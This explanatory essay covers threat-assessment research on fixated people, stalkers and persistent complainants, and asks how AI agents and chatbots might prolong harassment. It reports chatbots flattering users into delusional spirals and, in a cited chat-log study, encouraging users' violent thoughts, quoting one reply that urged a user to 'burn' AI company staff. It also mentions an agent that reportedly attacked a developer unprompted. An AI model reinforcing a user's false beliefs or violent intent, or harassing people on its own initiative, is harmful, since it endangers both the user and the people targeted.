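# What threat assessment research on fixated individuals implies for persistent AI-driven harassment

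## What threat assessment is and what it means by fixation

Threat assessment means judging from a person's behaviour and circumstances whether they may harm a particular target, and acting to prevent it. Police officers, psychologists and forensic psychiatrists (psychiatrists who specialise in patients in trouble with the law) often do this work together. According to *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence* (2024), it began as an attempt to work out how to prevent attacks on public figures when such attacks are so infrequent.

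Most of the people threat assessors deal with never attack anyone. They mostly write to or about the same target, sometimes for years, out of love, grievance or delusion, and the writing itself does harm. Language models can now produce almost any number of letters, complaints and posts, and software built around a model can keep producing them while the person who started it is asleep. Few cases of harassment by such software have been documented so far, so anyone who wants to understand it has to start from what assessors learned about people who wrote their messages themselves.

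### Fixation, grievance and stalking

Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, define fixation as an intense preoccupation "pursued to an abnormally intense degree". Its object may be a person or a cause, and British practice adds places. Intensity alone would also include many harmless hobbies, and other definitions require some disruption to the person's life. The abstract of *Cognitive‐affective drivers of fixation in threat assessment* reserves the term "pathological fixation" for a preoccupation accompanied by decline in the person's social and working life. Superintendent Lorraine Busby-McVey (2025), who is responsible for Britain's specialist unit, gave a public inquiry a similar definition, in which the preoccupation interferes with day-to-day life.

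An anonymised case from James, Farnham and Wilson (2014), in *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*, shows the point at which a dispute becomes a fixation. A man objected to a mobile phone mast in his road. He wrote to the telephone company, the local papers and his member of parliament (MP), and he started a petition. The MP took his side and wrote to the company three times. So far this is ordinary local politics, even if he was wrong about phone masts.

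Then the man's daughter developed cancer, and he blamed the mast. He saw the MP around fifteen times in three years. When the MP could not get him what he wanted, the man concluded that the MP was colluding with the company. His employer dismissed him for repeatedly taking time off to complain and demonstrate, and his wife left, taking their daughter. By then he had a website called The Mast Conspiracy, where he argued that citizens may use violence against a criminal government. His subject was still the mast, but now no reply could settle the matter, he saw everyone who failed to help as a culprit, and he carried on even after losing his job and his family.

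He was driven by a grievance, a lasting sense of having been wronged that a person feels entitled to avenge or put right. Most people have grievances and live with them. Clinicians call it querulous complaining when someone pursues complaints or lawsuits far beyond what the matter could justify, with growing harm to themselves and others. *Grievance-fuelled violence*, a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, points out that separate groups of researchers have studied extremists, mass murderers, stalkers and the fixated, although political and personal motives are hard to separate in practice.

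Stalking is repeated unwanted contact or intrusion that causes fear or distress. *Study of Stalkers* places it on a spectrum that merges into normal behaviour, such as trying to start or revive a relationship, and makes the victim's experience central to the definition. Fixation, by contrast, describes the pursuer, so a man can be fixated on a singer without ever sending a letter. A stream of messages can also frighten its recipient even if no fixated person wrote them.

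British officials also use the phrase "violence-fixated individuals". In the Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), it refers to people who are preoccupied with violence itself and have no clear ideology. They do not necessarily have a particular target. "Fixated" does not have that meaning below.

### Where the field came from

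Modern threat assessment draws on two bodies of research, which developed separately in the United States. Law enforcement agencies studied threats to public figures, while academic psychiatrists and psychologists studied stalking in the general population. American media adopted the word "stalker" in the late 1980s, originally for people who pursued celebrities, according to the foreword to Meloy's *The Scientific Pursuit of Stalking* (2006).

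The two lines met in Britain, where psychiatrists and psychologists from Britain, Australia and the United States formed the Fixated Research Group after the Home Office, the interior ministry, invited bids for research in 2003. *The Stalking and Harassment of Public Figures* (Garratt and James, 2010) summarises the project, which examined 8,000 police files on people who had sent troubling messages to the royal family or tried to get near them, 23 attacks on western European politicians between 1990 and 2004, and another 23 on British royalty going back to 1778. Of the people in the files, 83% showed signs of serious mental illness. Fixated people carried out all 13 of the attacks on politicians that ended in death or serious injury. About half of those who attacked politicians had given obvious warnings, including deluded letters, lawsuits against the government, posters and leaflets.

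The Metropolitan Police acted on this in October 2006 by opening the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC), which began as a pilot and became permanently funded in 2009. Its staffing was new, with nurses, psychiatrists and psychologists from the National Health Service (NHS) working as full members of a police unit. Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands have since set up units on the same model.

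James and colleagues think we can learn something, within limits, about someone hounding a schoolteacher or a software developer from research on people who write to the Queen. They report that the factors associated with persistence, and with escalation, look similar for public figures and ordinary victims once researchers exclude former sexual partners. That is a large exception, because former partners account for much ordinary stalking. James and colleagues recommend applying findings from one group to the other only "tentatively".

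### Why assessors do not try to predict violence

James and colleagues use an imaginary surveillance camera to explain why nobody should expect a score that picks out future attackers. The camera correctly flags a dangerous fixated person 99% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless person only 1% of the time. No real instrument comes close to that accuracy. In a city of a million people where one in 10,000 is dangerous, the camera would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous people, but also 9,999 harmless ones. A flagged person would therefore have a slightly less than 1% chance of being dangerous.

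There is a compact way to do this sum, and it works for any piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how much more often the sign appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. For the camera it is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The rule is:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

If one person in 10,000 is dangerous, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 99 gives new odds of 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101, which is the same chance of just under 1%. If instead three people in every ten were dangerous, the prior odds would be 3 to 7, the new odds would be 297 to 7, and the same camera's alarm would be right 97.7% of the time. A sign with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however alarming it looks. Multiplying the ratios of two signs is valid only if the signs are independent, so ten complaints drafted by one person cannot be counted as ten separate signs.

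The rule also shows what is missing from studies that start from attackers and look back. The US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study, from the 1990s, found that 77% of the people who attacked public figures, or came close to it, had a history of speaking or writing about the target. That figure is the numerator of a likelihood ratio, which also needs a denominator, the rate at which people who never attack do the same. British politicians and royals alone receive tens of thousands of bizarre communications a year.

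FTAC tries to find the small group from which violence is most likely to come, rather than predict which individuals will be violent. It then tries to reduce what makes each member of the group more dangerous, for example by treating a psychosis or removing a shotgun. Its founders compare this to preventing heart attacks. A doctor cannot tell which smoker with high blood pressure will have one, but treating all such patients prevents some heart attacks. Most of the people the unit acts on would never have hurt anyone. Intervening is easier to defend when it provides medical care the person needed anyway than when its only purpose is to restrain them.

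### Levels of concern and kinds of harm

An assessor who has just read a threatening email must decide quickly how to respond while knowing very little about its author. James and colleagues distinguish this decision from risk assessment, which clinicians carry out with a full file and more time. The quick decision produces a level of concern. At FTAC, high concern calls for an urgent response and moderate concern for a prompt one, while low concern requires no further action. Staff must set the level on the day the case arrives, and they revise it as they learn more. They use a list of 38 risk factors to check that they have not overlooked anything.

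Concern also depends on circumstances that a risk rating leaves out. Garratt and James note that a very dangerous man locked in a maximum-security hospital is high risk but of low concern. If he is released, concern rises even though he has not changed.

Assessors worry about more than violence. Using the Stalking Risk Profile, the manual FTAC adopted for its fuller assessments, they judge five risks separately in public figure cases: violence, escalation to more intrusive behaviour, persistence, disruption of the target's life or work, and the damage that pursuers do to themselves. They judge them separately because different facts predict each one. For example, someone can be very likely to continue for years but very unlikely ever to attack anyone. FTAC's own list of harms also includes distress to staff and families, public embarrassment and the working hours spent dealing with the behaviour.

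These are the harms that most targets actually suffer. When James and his colleagues surveyed the House of Commons, 192 of the 239 MPs who replied had experienced intrusive or harassing behaviour. Only 37% of members answered, and those who had been harassed may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the other MPs had been harassed, the share would be near 30%. MPs have office staff to open their post, whereas a private person has to read the messages and answer an employer's questions alone, so the same campaign would probably cause them more fear, lost work and damage to their reputation. This is an inference, because FTAC's research concerns prominent people.

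### How a referral moves through FTAC

Correspondence offices and protection officers screen messages before they reach FTAC, using an FTAC checklist that covers the writer's behaviour, beliefs, motives and emotional state. This screening raises the prior odds in the rule above before any specialist looks at the case.

The mast case reached FTAC as an email to the MP, copied to the prime minister, warning that unless the matter was resolved "someone will have to die". A police officer and a psychiatric nurse assess each referral together. Within two hours the duty team had found an old assault conviction, letters to the Queen about masts, a recent angry visit to the MP's office and a shotgun licence. They rated the case high concern until someone could show otherwise, and a police sergeant and a consultant psychiatrist approved their plan. Local police removed the gun that afternoon. Meanwhile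 the nurse traced the man's family doctor, who described an earlier hospital admission with a possible psychotic illness. The unit seeks medical information only after it has set a level of concern.

FTAC staff visited him at home the next morning. He was polite and said he had no plans to harm anyone. A local social worker who came along saw no cause for concern. The FTAC team used its structured list of risk factors and asked for an urgent assessment for compulsory admission to hospital. That night he threw a stone through a window of the MP's house while the MP's wife and children were inside. He was treated and had a relapse, but a year or so later he was working part-time and seeing his daughter. This is a single case that ended well, and the unit's own staff chose it. They do report their mistake in recording his claims to have been a special forces soldier, a policeman and a lawyer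 as probable delusions, when all three were true.

Visits like that one are now rare. Busby-McVey told the Nottingham Inquiry that FTAC does not routinely contact the people referred to it. Its job is to prompt local police or health services to act. The inquiry is examining how public bodies dealt with Valdo Calocane, who killed three people in the city. It was interested in FTAC because Calocane had turned up at the London headquarters of the security service MI5 two years before the attacks. A detective and a social worker at FTAC looked for evidence that he was fixated on the building or posed a threat to it, found none and closed the referral. Busby-McVey maintains that the unit's newer procedures would have led to the same result. If so, the case shows a limit of the concept of fixation as well as of the unit, because a man can be extremely dangerous without being attached to a particular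 target.

FTAC received 3,118 referrals in 2024–25, up from 2,225 in 2019, though a new computer system that logs referrals separately explains part of the rise. Few referrals are emergencies. According to the Metropolitan Police (2025), staff initially rated 20 of the cases they took on between January 2024 and September 2025 as high concern, 692 as moderate and 261 as low.

About 88% of referrals concern people who write but do not show up in person. Among the first hundred cases that FTAC rated medium or high concern during its pilot years, 66% had come to notice through an approach, meaning an attempt to get physically near the target, and 19% through writing. These figures can't be compared directly because they come from different periods and different stages of the process, but they are consistent with the field's general tendency to worry most about people who make approaches.

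### What an AI agent is

Software can take over the writing part of this. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. In a chatbot, the model replies to a person's message, then does nothing until that person types again. The man with the mast could have had a chatbot draft his letters, but he would still have had to ask for each one, find the address and send it.

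An AI agent is the same kind of model run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are other programs it can use, such as a web search, an email account or a browser that fills in forms. When the model's output calls for a tool, the software runs it, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process, with no person prompting each step. In the simplest version, memory is a set of saved notes that the software gives the model at the next session, so that work begun on Monday can resume on Thursday with a record of who has already been sent a letter. Many agents also have a timer that starts the loop every hour or every morning, even when nobody is at the keyboard.

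The operator is the person who sets up the agent and can stop it. An operator might read every message before it goes out, or might type one instruction, such as "write to each councillor every week until the mast comes down", and not look again for a month. In both cases, threat assessment can assess only the operator, because software has no daily life for a preoccupation to interfere with.

This matters for definitions of fixation that include harm to the person's own life. Much of what assessors read in a case file is a record of effort. The mast campaign took up the man's working days until he had no job, and his willingness to give up so much was part of what distinguished him from an ordinary objector. If an agent had done the writing, he might have kept the job, and an assessor looking for interference with daily life might have missed him, even though his belief that the MP was in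 league with the company could have been just as strong. This raises the question of which findings about human harassers depend on harassment requiring such sacrifice.

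## Why some harassers persist, and what they would hand to an agent

How much of a campaign a harasser would hand over to software depends on his motive. FTAC's manual, the Stalking Risk Profile, sorts stalkers by motive, using categories that go back to *Study of Stalkers*. In that paper, the forensic psychiatrist Paul Mullen and his colleagues examined 145 people referred by courts, police, doctors and others to a clinic in Victoria, Australia, in the mid-1990s. Each had made at least ten unwanted approaches or communications over at least four weeks. About four in five were men.

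### Five motives

Rejected stalkers, 52 of the 145, start stalking when a relationship breaks down. The target is usually a former partner, though a few pursued an estranged mother or a lost friend. They want reconciliation or revenge, and often both. According to *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* (2006), which uses the same categories, the pursuit lasts partly because it becomes a substitute for the relationship that ended. A man who spends his evenings outside his ex-wife's house, for example, keeps some connection to her. In Psychiatric News' *Stalker Classification Aids Diagnosis, Treatment*, Mullen attributed this persistence to "narcissistic entitlement" and a belief that this is the only relationship for them.

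Another 49 were intimacy seekers, who want a relationship with someone they see as their true love. They choose strangers, acquaintances and professionals such as doctors, and are prominent among people who stalk celebrities. More than half of the 49 were convinced that the target already loved them. Intimacy seekers persist because they experience each letter or visit as part of a mutual relationship, often the only one they have.

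Incompetent stalkers (22 people) want a date or a sexual encounter. They know the target isn't interested but hope persistence will help. Since they don't regard the target as unique and get little satisfaction from the pursuit, they tend to give up fairly quickly and bother someone else.

Resentful stalkers set out to frighten, and the feeling of power sustains them. Half of the 16 had a vendetta against a particular person, such as the doctor whom one man blamed for missing his wife's cancer. The other half had a general sense of grievance and picked targets at random. One of these had just suffered a humiliating professional rejection and followed a young woman who looked attractive, wealthy and happy.

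The remaining six were predatory stalkers, men preparing a sexual attack. Stalkers of this type watch the intended victim, collect information and rehearse the attack in fantasy, and they enjoy the power this gives them. The victim may never know that anyone is following them.

The categories overlap, and Mullen and his colleagues called them tentative. How common each type appears also depends on who refers people to the clinic. *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (2026) covers 217 adults whom a forensic service in Melbourne assessed between 2012 and 2016, most of them on referral from probation. Three quarters were rejected stalkers and only 5% were intimacy seekers, compared with about a third of the original sample. The resentful share hardly changed, at 11% in the original sample and 12% in the later one.

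### How long harassment lasts

Much stalking is over quickly. For *The prevalence and nature of stalking in the Australian community* (2002), Purcell, Pathé and Mullen posted a questionnaire to 3,700 people on the electoral roll. Of the 1,844 who replied, 432 (23%) had experienced stalking, and for 197 of them it had lasted a month or more. In 2004 the same team found that durations fell into two clusters with little in between. The second edition of *Stalkers and Their Victims*, by Mullen, Pathé and Purcell, describes both. The brief kind lasts a day or so and consists of repeated approaches and following, usually by a stranger or casual contact who is making a clumsy romantic attempt or is angry about a slight. The lasting kind goes on for many months, usually comes from former partners or acquaintances, and involves more messages, threats and violence.

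Nearly half of stalking cases end within two weeks, and those that last longer typically continue for months. The 2006 paper on managing stalking risk states that "the longer stalking has lasted, the longer it is likely to persist." AI agents might therefore matter in two ways. They might lengthen campaigns that would have been long anyway, or they might turn one-day outbursts into campaigns.

*A study of the predictors of persistence in stalking situations* (2009) used logistic regression to estimate how strongly different factors were associated with persistence among 200 stalkers. Acquaintances of the target persisted longest and strangers gave up soonest. Stalking also tended to last longer when the stalker was over 30, had a psychosis, sent the target unsolicited materials, or had an intimacy-seeking or resentful motive.

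This conflicts with *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation*, according to which resentful stalkers rarely persist for long and former partners are among the most persistent. But that paper acknowledges relying on clinical impressions where it lacked systematic data, so the 2009 result probably deserves more weight. The disagreement matters here because an agent would be most useful to resentful stalkers.

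Some stalkers come back after years. *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)* (2022) followed 100 offenders from a forensic clinic for an average of 13.47 years, and 45 of them came to the attention of police or courts for stalking again. *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking* cites a different follow-up of 146 people that found a rate of 30% over roughly six years. These figures mix people who never stopped with people who started again, and police records miss a good deal of stalking.

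Assessors have no dependable way to tell, a few weeks into a case, who will still be writing years later. In the 2026 study, clinicians rated about fifty people who were still actively stalking as low, moderate or high risk for continuing. The ratings did not separate those who later faced new charges from those who didn't, and the moderate group reoffended sooner than the high group. An earlier study at the same service had got better results. One explanation is that clinicians acted on their own ratings, and that treatment and probation held back the people they were most worried about. Another is that the ratings don't work well in daily practice.

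### People who pursue an institution

Most stalkers want something from one individual, whereas querulous complainants usually target an institution first. They rely on paperwork more than any other harassers in this literature. Courts call some of them vexatious litigants, though Coffey, Brodsky and Sams prefer the term "hyperlitigious".

Lester, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Unusually persistent complainants*, asked staff at six Australian ombudsmen's offices to fill in questionnaires about 52 people they considered unusually persistent. As controls, the staff also described 44 ordinary complainants of the same sex and similar age with broadly similar complaints. The persistent group's cases had lasted 35 months on average, compared with 8.3 months for the controls. Sixty per cent of the persistent group had sent more than ten letters, compared with 9% of controls, and a quarter had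 sent letters of more than 100 pages. More than a third had taken the matter to at least four other agencies, which none of the controls had done.

About 60% of each group wanted compensation, so money doesn't explain the difference. But 43% of the persistent group wanted someone dismissed or prosecuted, compared with 11% of controls. A quarter of the persistent group wanted public recognition of their struggle, and 14% wanted the people they blamed to be publicly exposed or humiliated. No control asked for either. An ombudsman cannot supply these things, so the complaint has no obvious way to end, even when the office does its job properly.

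Mullen and Lester (2006), in *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners*, describe a businessman in his late forties who complained to his bank manager about irregularities in his mortgage papers. The irregularities were real but minor and, if anything, in his favour. When the bank rejected the complaint, he went to the banking ombudsman, stopped paying the mortgage and sued. Over the next year he took his complaint to the human rights commissioner, the securities regulator and a consumer organisation, and filed more lawsuits. Eventually he also blamed judges, his wife, the prime minister and the secret services. About four years in, he made bomb threats against courts and banks. By then he was bankrupt and living alone, and he expected the public to recognise him as one of the great reformers of his generation.

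There are good reasons to be careful with this research. Lester and colleagues let complaints staff choose who counted as persistent, so we would expect those people to have written a lot. Pal (2004), in *In defence of complainants*, objected that no independent lawyer had looked at the complaints, which leaves readers unable to judge their merits. Even the staff thought that only about half of the original complaints in each group had received a reasonable response at first. Mullen and Lester also describe a notorious mistake in Finland. In 1977 a television salesman accused his employer of large-scale tax evasion, and doctors diagnosed him with querulous paranoia. He underwent compulsory treatment, but his allegations later proved to be true.

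The likelihood ratio shows how easily this could happen again. The Australian agencies estimated that unusually persistent complainants were a fraction of 1% of the people who brought grievances but took up 15% to 30% of all resources. Suppose they are one in 200, so the prior odds are 1 to 199. Sending more than ten letters has a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 9, or about 6.7. That raises the odds to 6.7 to 199, so someone who sends that many letters has about a 3% chance of being an unusually persistent complainant. If the controls are typical, nearly everyone who sends an ombudsman more than ten letters is an ordinary complainant.

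### Would an agent serve the purpose?

None of these researchers asked what a harasser would delegate to an agent, so the answers here are inferred from motive. Stalking Risk Profile's *Types of Stalking*, a guide for professionals, explains that the five categories concentrate on the function the behaviour serves for the stalker. This suggests asking whether the behaviour would still serve that function if an agent carried it out.

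Harassment by an agent would mostly give a resentful stalker what he wants. A new accusation online every morning frightens the target no matter who typed it, and the stalker can have the same agent watch for signs of distress and report them. He could hand over the research, drafting and posting, but not damage to the target's property, which resentful stalkers commit more often than most other stalkers. Some of the satisfaction may also come from doing it personally, and nobody has tested how much of the feeling of power remains when an agent does the work.

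Querulous complainants have even more to gain from an agent. It can fill in forms, assemble appendices and find the next agency to complain to, tasks that take up much of their time. They also seem quick to adopt new channels. In the ombudsman study, 19% of the persistent group used email, compared with 4% of controls, and 56% used fax, compared with 32%.

But they don't always like having someone else represent them. A quarter of them insisted on their day in court, and 31% turned up at the office without an appointment. Mullen and Lester describe people who dismiss one lawyer after another, and litigants who represent themselves because they trust nobody else to argue their case. Some would presumably stop using an AI agent too if it toned down their accusations.

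An intimacy seeker has much less reason to delegate. He experiences writing the letters as part of the relationship, so even a thousand letters written by an agent would give him very little. He might still want an agent to find the target's address or track her public appearances. A chatbot that agrees she loves him poses a different danger, because it may strengthen that belief rather than save him work.

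Rejected stalkers are hard to classify because their aims change between reconciliation and revenge. A man who wants reconciliation needs his former partner to answer him, which revenge doesn't require. The same man might write his own pleas in the evening and leave an agent to send complaints to her employer overnight. An agent could also open a new account whenever she blocked the old one, and alert him if she replied.

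The worry with incompetent stalkers is how many people they could target. They already drop one person and move on to the next because each attempt takes effort and brings little reward. If an agent makes the approaches, a man can pursue fifty people at once, and a timer he forgot to turn off can keep triggering messages to someone he no longer remembers. Predatory stalkers would have little use for messages, but they might use an agent to work out someone's daily routine from public posts. This is dangerous even if the campaign is short and the target never notices it.

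All of this assumes that a person wants something from the target. It doesn't cover an agent that starts a conflict without being told to, which may be what happened in 2026 when an agent published an attack on the software developer Scott Shambaugh.

### Evidence against delegation

Stalkers could always pay or persuade other people to help, but few did. Of the 145 in *Study of Stalkers*, three hired detective agencies and three persuaded acquaintances to join the pursuit, which is about 4% at most. But 86% repeatedly approached the target in public, and only three people used just one form of harassment. Judging by these figures, most stalkers want to be there in person.

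But they may also mean that some stalkers would happily have delegated and had nobody to delegate to, because detectives are expensive and friends have scruples. If so, a cheap agent would change things considerably. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Nature and dynamics of stalking* asks how stalkers use private investigators. It also describes stalkers who use complaints and legal proceedings to stay in contact with the target, so that a court or an ombudsman unwillingly does part of the work for them. Twelve of the 145 had started spurious legal actions.

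Comparisons of online and offline stalking are a partial test, since email let people send messages with almost no effort or expense long before agents existed. In a questionnaire study of 1,051 people who described themselves as stalking victims, nearly half reported some harassment over the internet, but the researchers judged that only 7.2% had experienced cyberstalking. The course and effects of the stalking were broadly similar regardless of how much took place online. Cavezza and McEwan (2014) studied 36 online stalkers from a forensic sample and found that they were more likely than offline stalkers to be former partners. If that holds generally, many online stalkers already know where the target lives.

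The findings are mixed. *Protection Against Pursuit*, which uses a 2006 national survey of American crime victims, reports significant differences between victims of stalking and of cyberstalking. Another survey found that online episodes tended to be shorter than offline ones. This second result counts against the view that harassment ends mainly because of the effort involved, since online harassment takes less effort and should therefore last longer. It isn't decisive, because someone still had to write each email, and people who choose email may have been less committed to begin with.

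### A model of stopping

Some arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that on any given day a harasser has a 2% chance of stopping because he is tired of the effort, a 1% chance of stopping because someone intervenes, and a 1% chance of stopping because he has lost interest. These numbers are invented. Together they give roughly a 4% chance of stopping each day, and the average duration is one divided by that chance:

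1 / 0.04 = 25 days

Now let an agent do the work, so that fatigue no longer counts. The daily chance falls to 2% and the average duration doubles:

1 / 0.02 = 50 days

The number of long campaigns increases by far more than the average length does. The chance that a campaign is still going after 180 days is 0.96^180, or about 1 in 1,550. With fatigue removed, it is 0.98^180, or about 1 in 38, so six-month campaigns would be around forty times as common.

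The result depends almost entirely on the share of stopping that is due to fatigue. If that share is *f*, removing fatigue multiplies the average duration by 1 / (1 − *f*). In the example *f* is one half, so the duration doubles. If *f* were one tenth, the duration would rise by 11%. Nobody has measured *f* for any type of harasser.

The model's most serious flaw is that it assumes the same chance of stopping every day. With a 4% daily chance, 44% of harassers would stop within two weeks, which happens to be close to the real figure of nearly half. But anyone who reached day 15 would continue for another 25 days on average, whereas real stalkers who get that far usually continue for many months. A better model would have at least two groups, one that stops almost at once and one that hardly stops at all, and fatigue might matter much more in one group than in the other.

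The three reasons for stopping also affect one another. An agent that sends fifty messages a day gives the police and the platform more evidence, and if that raised the daily chance of intervention from 1% to 3%, the average would drop back to 25 days. But an agent on a timer can keep going after its operator has lost interest. If neither fatigue nor boredom stopped it, only the 1% daily chance of intervention would remain, and the average would be 100 days. The model also measures only how many days the harassment lasts, while a target may care more about how many messages arrive each day.

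### Is motive or effort the limit?

A sceptic can point out that the worst harassers never needed any help, and that the tedium of typing probably wouldn't have made any of them stop sooner. The longest case in *Study of Stalkers* had lasted 20 years. Boston Bar Association's *Vexatious litigation a vexing problem* describes a Massachusetts litigant whom two courts had barred from filing new cases without permission, and who responded by filing suits in courts from New Jersey to Georgia. The businessman with the mortgage gave up his firm, his marriage and his friends.

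Research on predictors tends to support the same conclusion. In the 2009 study, persistence was associated with motive and the relationship with the target, and *Risk Factors for Stalking Persistence and Violence among Intimate Partner Stalkers* lists the wish for reconciliation among the correlates. If fatigue explains only a tenth of the stopping among people who would typically go on for a year, giving them an agent would add about forty days of harassment, which is bad for the target but doesn't change the nature of the problem.

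The sceptic is probably right about these people, but they are a selected group. Clinics and ombudsmen's offices see those who carried on however much effort it took. They don't see someone who wrote two furious letters, found the third too much trouble and stopped. None of these studies measured effort, so they cannot show that it made no difference.

Even persistent harassers are limited by the hours in a day. A querulous complainant who already spends every waking hour on his case may not pursue it for any longer with an AI agent, but he can send several times as much. If such people now take up 20% of an agency's working time and their output tripled, with each item still needing the same attention, they would take up 43% of a larger total workload.

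The effort a grievance takes may also make it harder to drop, which neither side of the argument allows for. Mullen and Lester compare querulous complainants to gamblers who have lost so much that only a really big win can save them. On this view, the sacrifice is part of what makes it impossible to stop. A man who has lost his job and his family over a phone mast has to be right about it, since otherwise he lost them for nothing. If an agent had written his letters, he might still have had both, and his wife could have told him he was being unreasonable. Mullen and Lester think that people become querulous partly because they lack, or ignore, the moderating opinions of family and friends. So for some people an agent could make a grievance easier to drop. This is speculation, but it follows from the clinical descriptions at least as naturally as the opposite prediction.

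Harassers who now stop within two weeks are the most likely to change their behaviour if they can use an agent. Nobody knows how many of them stop because their anger fades and how many because the next step is too much effort. Suppose that, of 100 harassers, 50 would stop early and 50 would go on for months. If five of the early stoppers set up an agent while they were angry and never got round to switching it off, there would be 55 long campaigns instead of 50, and those five people might barely remember the target.

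## How a chatbot can strengthen a fixation

People with a grievance usually talk about it, and eventually a friend changes the subject or tells them they are overdoing it. Mullen and Lester thought that querulous complainants get worse partly because they lack such friends or ignore them. A chatbot is available at any hour, responds however often the user repeats the story, and often gives replies that agree with the user. It could therefore affect a harasser's beliefs well before he gives any tasks to an AI agent.

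### How the belief builds up

A man whose girlfriend has left him might ask a chatbot why, writing that she was cold for months and then told his sister that he needed help. The chatbot has only his side of the story. Training has also made many chatbots prone to agreeing with users and flattering them, which researchers call sycophancy. The chatbot might therefore go further than he did, calling her behaviour "manipulation" and connecting two incidents that he had mentioned separately.

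The next evening he asks why a manipulative woman would contact his sister. He is now stating the chatbot's suggestion as fact, and its second answer builds on it, although nothing new has happened between him and his ex-girlfriend. When he shows the analysis to his sister, she calls it nonsense and begs him to see a doctor. He types that in as well, and the chatbot suggests that his ex may have turned her against him, which makes the person most likely to talk him out of his suspicions seem part of the plot.

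The first step is common in ordinary quarrels. Dupré, in *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, describes a couple whose ten-year-old son heard them arguing and texted them, asking them not to divorce. According to the husband, his wife asked ChatGPT to respond to the boy's message. (He is the one telling the story, so here too we have only one side of it.)

The likelihood ratio shows where the imaginary man's reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of true accusations and 80% of false ones. These numbers are invented, but a sycophantic chatbot's two rates would be similarly close. The likelihood ratio of its endorsement is then 90/80, or 1.125. If the odds that his ex was plotting against him were 1 to 20 before he asked, the endorsement raises them to 1.125 to 20, which is an increase in probability from 4.8% to 5.3%.

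He is more likely to treat the answer as the opinion of a frank friend, with a ratio of perhaps 3. If he asks on ten evenings and multiplies the ratios, his odds become 3^10 to 20, or 59,049 to 20, which is near certainty. The ratio of 3 was too high, and he should not have multiplied the ratios, because the ten answers were based on the same account and so were not independent. Even clear thinking may not fully protect him. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a simulation study in which sycophancy produced delusional spirals even in ideal reasoners.

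Forensic psychiatrists described something similar before chatbots existed. The businessman with the mortgage complaint rehearsed his grievance to one office after another, and most refused him. Each refusal added to his list of enemies, but it also gave him a chance to hear that he was wrong. Moore and colleagues point to psychological models in which an overvalued idea (a strongly held belief that falls short of a delusion) is more likely to become a delusion if it meets uncritical approval instead of other people's doubts. On that view, it would be worse for such a man to have a chatbot agree with him than to be refused by an ombudsman.

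This is an inference, since none of the older studies measured how often people rehearsed a grievance or what happened when someone agreed with them. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge that talking about a wish to hurt someone can help patients, and a man who vents his anger to a chatbot may be less inclined to write to his ex.

### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues studied real conversations of this kind. They recruited people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users. They obtained usable logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so some must have been very long.

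The researchers drew up 28 codes for message content, such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot dismissing counterevidence. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each one from 0 to 10 on the codes, with the three previous messages as context. In a check on 560 messages, the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.566 between the model and humans and 0.613 among the humans themselves. The codes are evidently hard to apply consistently. On whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the model's agreement with people was only 0.08.

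Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, though the caption of a chart that averages across participants gives the figure as more than 70%. The category is broad. It includes restating what the user has just said to signal understanding, which good listeners also do and which happened in 36.3% of chatbot messages. More worrying, 37.5% of the messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation. One reply predicted that a user would be interviewed, monitored "a little", validated and then "heavily recruited", which could reinforce an existing suspicion of being watched.

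The result of most interest to threat assessors is also one of the least reliable. Gemini flagged 133 messages in which users seemed to express violent thoughts about others, and two researchers read them all and confirmed 82. According to the paper's introduction and a chart caption, chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases. They discouraged violence in only 16.7%, according to the caption. But in the results section, the figure for encouragement or facilitation is 17%.

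Neither percentage comes with a count. A third of 82 would be about 27 messages, and 17% would be about 14. Since 33.3% of 82 is not a whole number, the chart probably uses a different denominator or weighting, and the 17% is so close to the chart's rate for discouragement that one of them may be an error. Even 14 messages would be serious. In one exchange, a man who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted to burn them, "do it with her beside you."

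These percentages can't be generalized to all chatbot users. The participants came forward because things had gone badly, and the study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it could not have found that most people come to no harm. It also had no comparison group of people who took the same beliefs to a chatbot and then dropped them. A few participants may account for most of the 82 violent messages.

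The logs are also limited as evidence for threat assessment because most of these people were not pursuing anyone. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the sentience of AI. The romantic attachments that the researchers counted were to the chatbot. The logs show how a chatbot can respond to a delusion over thousands of messages, but not whether it responds in the same way to an obsession with a former partner.

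### Fixations on real people

The evidence that chatbots can strengthen a fixation on a real person consists of individual cases. In February 2026 the technology site Futurism reported at least ten in which a chatbot had reinforced a user's fixation on someone. Cases collected by journalists can show that this has happened repeatedly, but not how often.

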